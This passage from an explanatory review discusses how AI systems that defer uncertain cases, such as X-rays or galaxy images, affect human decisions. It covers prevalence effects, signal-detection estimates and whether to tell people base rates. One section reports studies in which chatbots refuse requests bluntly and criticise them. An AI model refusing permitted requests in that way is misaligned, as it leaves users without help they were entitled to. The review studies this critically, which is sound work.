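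The strength of the wording also matters. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper on how language models express uncertainty, reports that people relied on an answer in 4% of cases when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began with "I am certain it's". The participants tested by Kim and colleagues were far more willing to go along with a doubtful answer. Their answers came with a fuller explanation and linked sources, which may have reassured them. Designers therefore can't expect a phrase like "I'm not sure" to have the same effect in every interface that shows an uncertain prediction.

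#### Refusing a request is different from deferring a case

Chatbots also decline to answer when a request breaks their rules. *Cannot or Should Not?*, an analysis of language model refusals, distinguishes cases where the model can't do what was asked from cases where it shouldn't. A deferral due to uncertainty is the first kind and tells the user about a limit of the AI, while a refusal on safety grounds also implies a judgment about her request.

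Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, studied how an AI's denials affect users, whether the cause is a technical limit or a policy. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied reactions to chatbots' safety restrictions. Wolczynski and colleagues summarize both as finding that people generally dislike refusals and become frustrated. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that users generally prefer refusals that include an explanation and an alternative.

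Chatbots often don't refuse in this way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that about 90% of the refusals it analysed were explicit and that none of the models softened them by expressing uncertainty. Only 3% of the refusals opened with an explanation. The models were more likely to criticise the request than to soften the refusal.

These findings apply only partly to deferral. Someone who asks a chatbot for help and is refused gets no help, and may feel accused of wrongdoing. A radiologist who gets a deferral notice was going to read the scan anyway, and the notice doesn't criticise her. She has less reason to be annoyed, though she may still find a bare message unhelpful. Preferences are also a poor guide to how well people decide. People who saw the AI say "I'm not sure, but…" were less willing to use it, yet they answered more questions correctly than people who saw it express no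 doubt.

#### Which reason should the message give?

*Beyond Compliance* (2026), a paper on AI systems that refuse requests from creative writers, reports that research on explaining refusals has mostly looked at two kinds of reason, ethical norms and training data that don't cover the request. A deferring AI might give a reason like the second, but a writer who wants a text has a different problem from a clinician who must make a diagnosis. Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation is that the AI advises when its input is valuable. They leave it to future work to compare this with other explanations, such as uncertainty, or with no explanation.

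The reason given for withholding advice could matter as much for later cases as for the current one. If a radiologist is told that a scan is blurred, she has no reason to distrust the AI's advice on the next sharp one. If she is told that the model was never trained on images from this machine, she should be wary of its advice on every scan from that machine, even when that advice is stated confidently.

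## Should people know which kinds of case the AI tends to defer?

A person who gets a deferral notice learns that the AI left this case to her, but not what deferred cases are usually like, such as how many show the disease. A badly wrong guess about this can bias her judgment of every case she receives. Pesenti and colleagues found that people sorted images less accurately when one kind dominated the deferred set. They suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, but haven't tested whether this helps. Experiments on searching for rare objects suggest that it could help, but could also replace one bias with another.

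### Why the deferred set has its own mix

A model usually sees few examples of a rare class in training, so its predictions for that class tend to be less confident. But even a model with perfectly calibrated scores would defer rare cases more often. Suppose 3.2% of X-rays show a disease, and one image contains evidence that is 30 times as likely with the disease as without it. The probability of disease rises to about 50%, and a threshold rule defers the image to a radiologist. In another image, equally strong evidence against the disease lowers the probability to about 0.1%, and the model clears the image with high confidence.

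In the chest X-ray test by Pesenti's team, the rarer class made up about 3% of all the images but roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred ones, if the test images had the same mix as the training images. This estimate treats the 38% to 48% that the team reported for its three deferral methods as the share of rarer-class images that were deferred. Those figures can't be the rarer class's share of the deferred images, because a tenth of all the images were deferred, and 38% of that tenth would be 3.8% of all the images, which is more than the rarer class's total.

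About 32 of every 1,000 such X-rays belong to the rarer class. The AI keeps 17 to 20 of these instead of deferring them to a person, and they make up only about 2% of all the images it keeps. The methods deferred about 9% of the common class, so an image from the rarer class was at least four times as likely to reach a person. When the researchers changed how unbalanced the training data were, the mix of deferred cases changed under all three methods.

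The mix of deferred cases varies between systems. The camera-trap rule tested by Bondi and colleagues deferred nearly as many images with animals as without. In the clinician experiment, Jabbour and colleagues chose 28 of the model's 135 predictions to withhold: 14 for pneumonia, 8 for heart failure and 6 for COPD. The model therefore abstained on pneumonia more than twice as often as on COPD. A user can't work out such patterns from the notice and may never see enough cases with known outcomes to learn them.

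### Sorting 150 galaxies

For their user study, Pesenti and colleagues analysed the answers of 226 people recruited online. Each person sorted 150 telescope images into "smooth" galaxies, which fade evenly from the centre, and "non-smooth" ones, which have visible features such as spiral arms or a bar. The researchers randomly assigned each person a set in which 50%, 90% or 10% of the galaxies were smooth. Everyone first saw six examples of each class and practised on four images. Participants received no feedback on whether their answers were right.

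All three groups read the same instructions, which said that an AI had been sorting galaxy images but had "decided it was safer/better to involve a human decision maker" for these 150. Participants therefore knew that the AI had deferred every image, but not why. The instructions didn't mention the mix of classes. If anything, seeing six examples of each class could have led participants to expect an even split.

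| Set | Correct on smooth galaxies | Correct on non-smooth galaxies | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 64% | 66% |

(The figures marked "about" are calculated from each group's overall accuracy.)

People who saw either skewed set did worse on the common class than the balanced group did (p < 0.001 for each). They did better on the rare class, though the gain was statistically significant only for non-smooth galaxies. All the groups' images came from the same two hand-picked pools of 135, so differences between the images can't easily explain the results.

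The paper's test found no significant overall effect of the mix (p = 0.74), even though accuracy dropped by ten points. The test gives both classes equal weight, so the losses on one class and the gains on the other nearly cancel out. But in a skewed set, nine images in ten belong to the class on which people got worse, so the losses outweigh the gains.

People in the 90% smooth set could tell galaxies apart about as well as the balanced group. A rough signal-detection calculation, like the one for the clinicians, gives a $d'$ of 1.39 for them, 1.36 for the balanced group and a somewhat lower 1.16 for the 10% smooth set. The groups differed in how readily they gave each answer. Based on the accuracies in the table, people called about 57% of the images smooth in the 90% smooth set and about 40% in the 10% smooth set. If they had judged each class as the balanced group did, those shares would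 have been 67% and 27%, so their answers moved towards an even split. Giving the more common answer for all 150 images would have scored 90% in either skewed set.

Every group that sorted the galaxies had heard about an AI. The experiment therefore shows how a lopsided set of images affects people who know the images were deferred, but any lopsided set might have the same effect.

### Missing what is rare, or expecting the answers to even out

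Earlier research on visual search gave reason to expect the opposite result. People miss a target more often when it is rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. Zhang and Houpt (2020) cite an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Radiologists show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped mammograms with cancer into a clinic's normal workload, bringing the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. Radiologists missed more of the cancers there than in a laboratory set where cancer was common.

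*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence to report one (a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations), but they were about as good at telling targets from other items. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

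Pesenti and colleagues think that their participants showed a *test-taker's effect* instead. A student who has answered "C" to four questions in a row may doubt a fifth C, because she expects the right answers to be spread more evenly. In the same way, a participant who has called eight galaxies in a row smooth may wrongly decide that the ninth has a spiral arm. Accuracy fell on the common class, as it should under the test-taker's effect, whereas the prevalence effect should have lowered it on the rare class.

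The researchers also ran an exploratory analysis of people's switches from one answer to the other. In the skewed sets, a switch was less likely to be correct the longer the run of identical answers before it. Each extra answer in the run lowered the odds of a correct switch by about 8% in the 90% smooth set and 5% in the 10% smooth set. The balanced set showed no such decline. The pattern is consistent with long runs making people uneasy.

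But someone who never thinks about runs could show the same decline. In the 90% smooth set, nearly all her longest runs would be of "smooth", so they would end with "non-smooth", an answer that was right only about one time in five in that set. Many of her short runs would be of "non-smooth", and switching back to "smooth" was nearly always right. If she judged every image separately with that group's accuracy, her switches would be correct about 64% of the time after a single answer and 27% after ten identical answers in a row. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences between images, which may remove part of this artefact. Still, the accuracies by class are better evidence against the prevalence effect than the runs are for the test-taker's effect.

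A third possibility is that the galaxy participants made these mistakes because they saw few clear examples of "non-smooth" galaxies and so widened their idea of the term. Psychologists call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. In some experiments, people judge whether dots on a range from blue to purple are blue. When blue dots become rare and nobody tells people whether they are right, they start to call purplish dots blue.

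Feedback seems to matter a great deal to whether people adjust when the mix of cases changes. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and experts to look for abnormal white blood cells. The share of images showing abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% without warning. Both groups became more reluctant to report an abnormal cell when they got feedback after every answer, but changed little without it.

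Experience may matter as well. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, gave doctors and medical students X-rays without feedback and without telling them what share showed a fracture. Specialists who regularly see hip fractures missed 24% of them when a fifth of the images showed one and 20% when four-fifths did. For everyone else, the miss rate rose from 25% to 28%. These differences are small, and only the contrast between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The galaxy participants, who had neither feedback nor any experience of how common each type is, made the same kind of mistake as the non-specialists, so their results may not predict what a radiologist would do.

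The remedy depends on the explanation. If people even out their answers because they expect an even split, telling them that the mix is uneven removes their reason to do so. If their idea of the category has drifted, they may need to look at the examples again.

### Telling people how common the target is

Nobody has repeated the galaxy experiment while telling participants the mix, but other researchers have told people how common a target was. Reed and colleagues did this in two studies reported in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*. In each, 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, of which 15 were abnormal. Before some readings, the researchers told them that 9, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal. Radiologists who expected 9 spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image, and those who expected 22 spent 17 to 18 seconds. Since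 15 images were abnormal every time, the change in the stated number alone roughly doubled the viewing time.

Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues report in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that, in eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays, radiologists looked longer when they expected more disease but were no more accurate. Littlefair and colleagues gave three groups of radiologists different prevalence figures for the same chest X-rays. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, the radiologists caught about as many abnormal images but cleared fewer of the normal ones, apparently as the stated prevalence rose.

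True figures can also bias people. In experiments that Trueblood (2022) describes, 57 students judged images of blood cells. Abnormal cells appeared in half of the images at first, and then in either 10% or 90%. Students were told the rate before each block and got no feedback. Those in the 10% group missed more abnormal cells, and those in the 90% group raised more false alarms. Since everyone was told the rate, the experiments can't show how students would have done otherwise. Zhang and Houpt found a stronger prevalence effect when people were told that targets were rare than when they learned it from experience.

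Telling people what to expect can also have little effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites two studies in which hints about how likely a target was on each trial didn't significantly change the prevalence effect, because people relied on what they had seen so far. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, found something similar when 48 students played firefighters removing explosive cylinders from a virtual building. The students trained with an average of either two or six explosive cylinders among 25. Before the test, they were correctly told whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same. Those who went from six to two removed more harmless cylinders than those whose number hadn't changed, as though they still expected six.

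The evidence is mixed on how strongly people respond to a stated rate. When they do respond, it fairly consistently shows that they spend more or less time looking, and that they have fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse. There is little sign that they get better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

### Correcting one bias without adding another

A change in the balance of errors can still be an improvement if people start out with the wrong expectation. Consider a radiologist who is used to finding a disease in about 3% of X-rays and now receives only the deferred ones, where the rate is about 14%. She sees a shadow that is ten times as likely with the disease as without it. By her usual rate, the patient has a 25% chance of being sick. By the rate in the deferred set, it is 62%. Knowing the mix should make her miss fewer sick patients, at the price of more false alarms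 and perhaps longer reading times. (This assumes that the shadow isn't also the reason the AI deferred.)

The galaxy participants had the opposite problem, because they split their answers too evenly for a set in which 90% of the galaxies were smooth. The same signal-detection calculation roughly estimates what would happen if they changed how readily they answered "smooth" without getting better at telling galaxies apart.

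| How people answer in the 90% smooth set | Correct on smooth galaxies | Correct on non-smooth galaxies | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 62% | 86% | about 65% |
| Favouring neither answer | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Making as few mistakes as possible | 99% | 19% | 91% |

A participant who knew the mix and wanted to make the fewest mistakes would answer "smooth" unless the evidence against it was very strong. She would be right far more often but would miss four-fifths of the non-smooth galaxies. That may not matter for galaxies, but if the rare class were tumours, it would defeat the purpose of sending those cases to a person. Her answers would still be rational if she treated a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad, so a hospital that states the rate should also make clear how much worse a miss is.

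Pesenti and colleagues suggest a vaguer message, that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which might avoid this. It gives people a reason to stop evening out their answers but no reason to favour either answer. If their results then matched the middle row of the table, they would gain about 11 points overall and lose 10 on the rare class. The message wouldn't help the radiologist much, who already knows that disease is rare and needs to hear that it is less rare among deferred cases.

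A single misleading sentence can do harm. In *Great expectations*, Tai and colleagues correctly told one group of searchers that each display could contain one or two targets, and falsely implied to another that some displays had none. The second group searched for less time and found fewer targets, although they also raised fewer false alarms. A hospital could mislead its staff in the same way if it gave them a rate copied from a developer's test data, or left the rate unchanged after adjusting the deferral threshold.

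The clinicians who missed more diagnoses when the model abstained had learned what a deferral means, but not that about half of the withheld conditions were present. Telling them this might have prevented some misses, if they had interpreted the notice as reassurance.

Practice may work better than a written explanation, since people tend to trust what they have seen more than what they have read. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect in the laboratory failed. One attempt that seemed to help gave people a burst of practice with common targets and full feedback before they searched for rare targets without feedback. Before introducing a deferring AI, a clinic could have its radiologists read a few dozen old deferred cases with known outcomes and see each answer immediately. The clinic would need to choose the mix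 of cases carefully. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger prevalence effect when people got feedback after every trial, so a practice set with almost no disease could teach radiologists to expect none.
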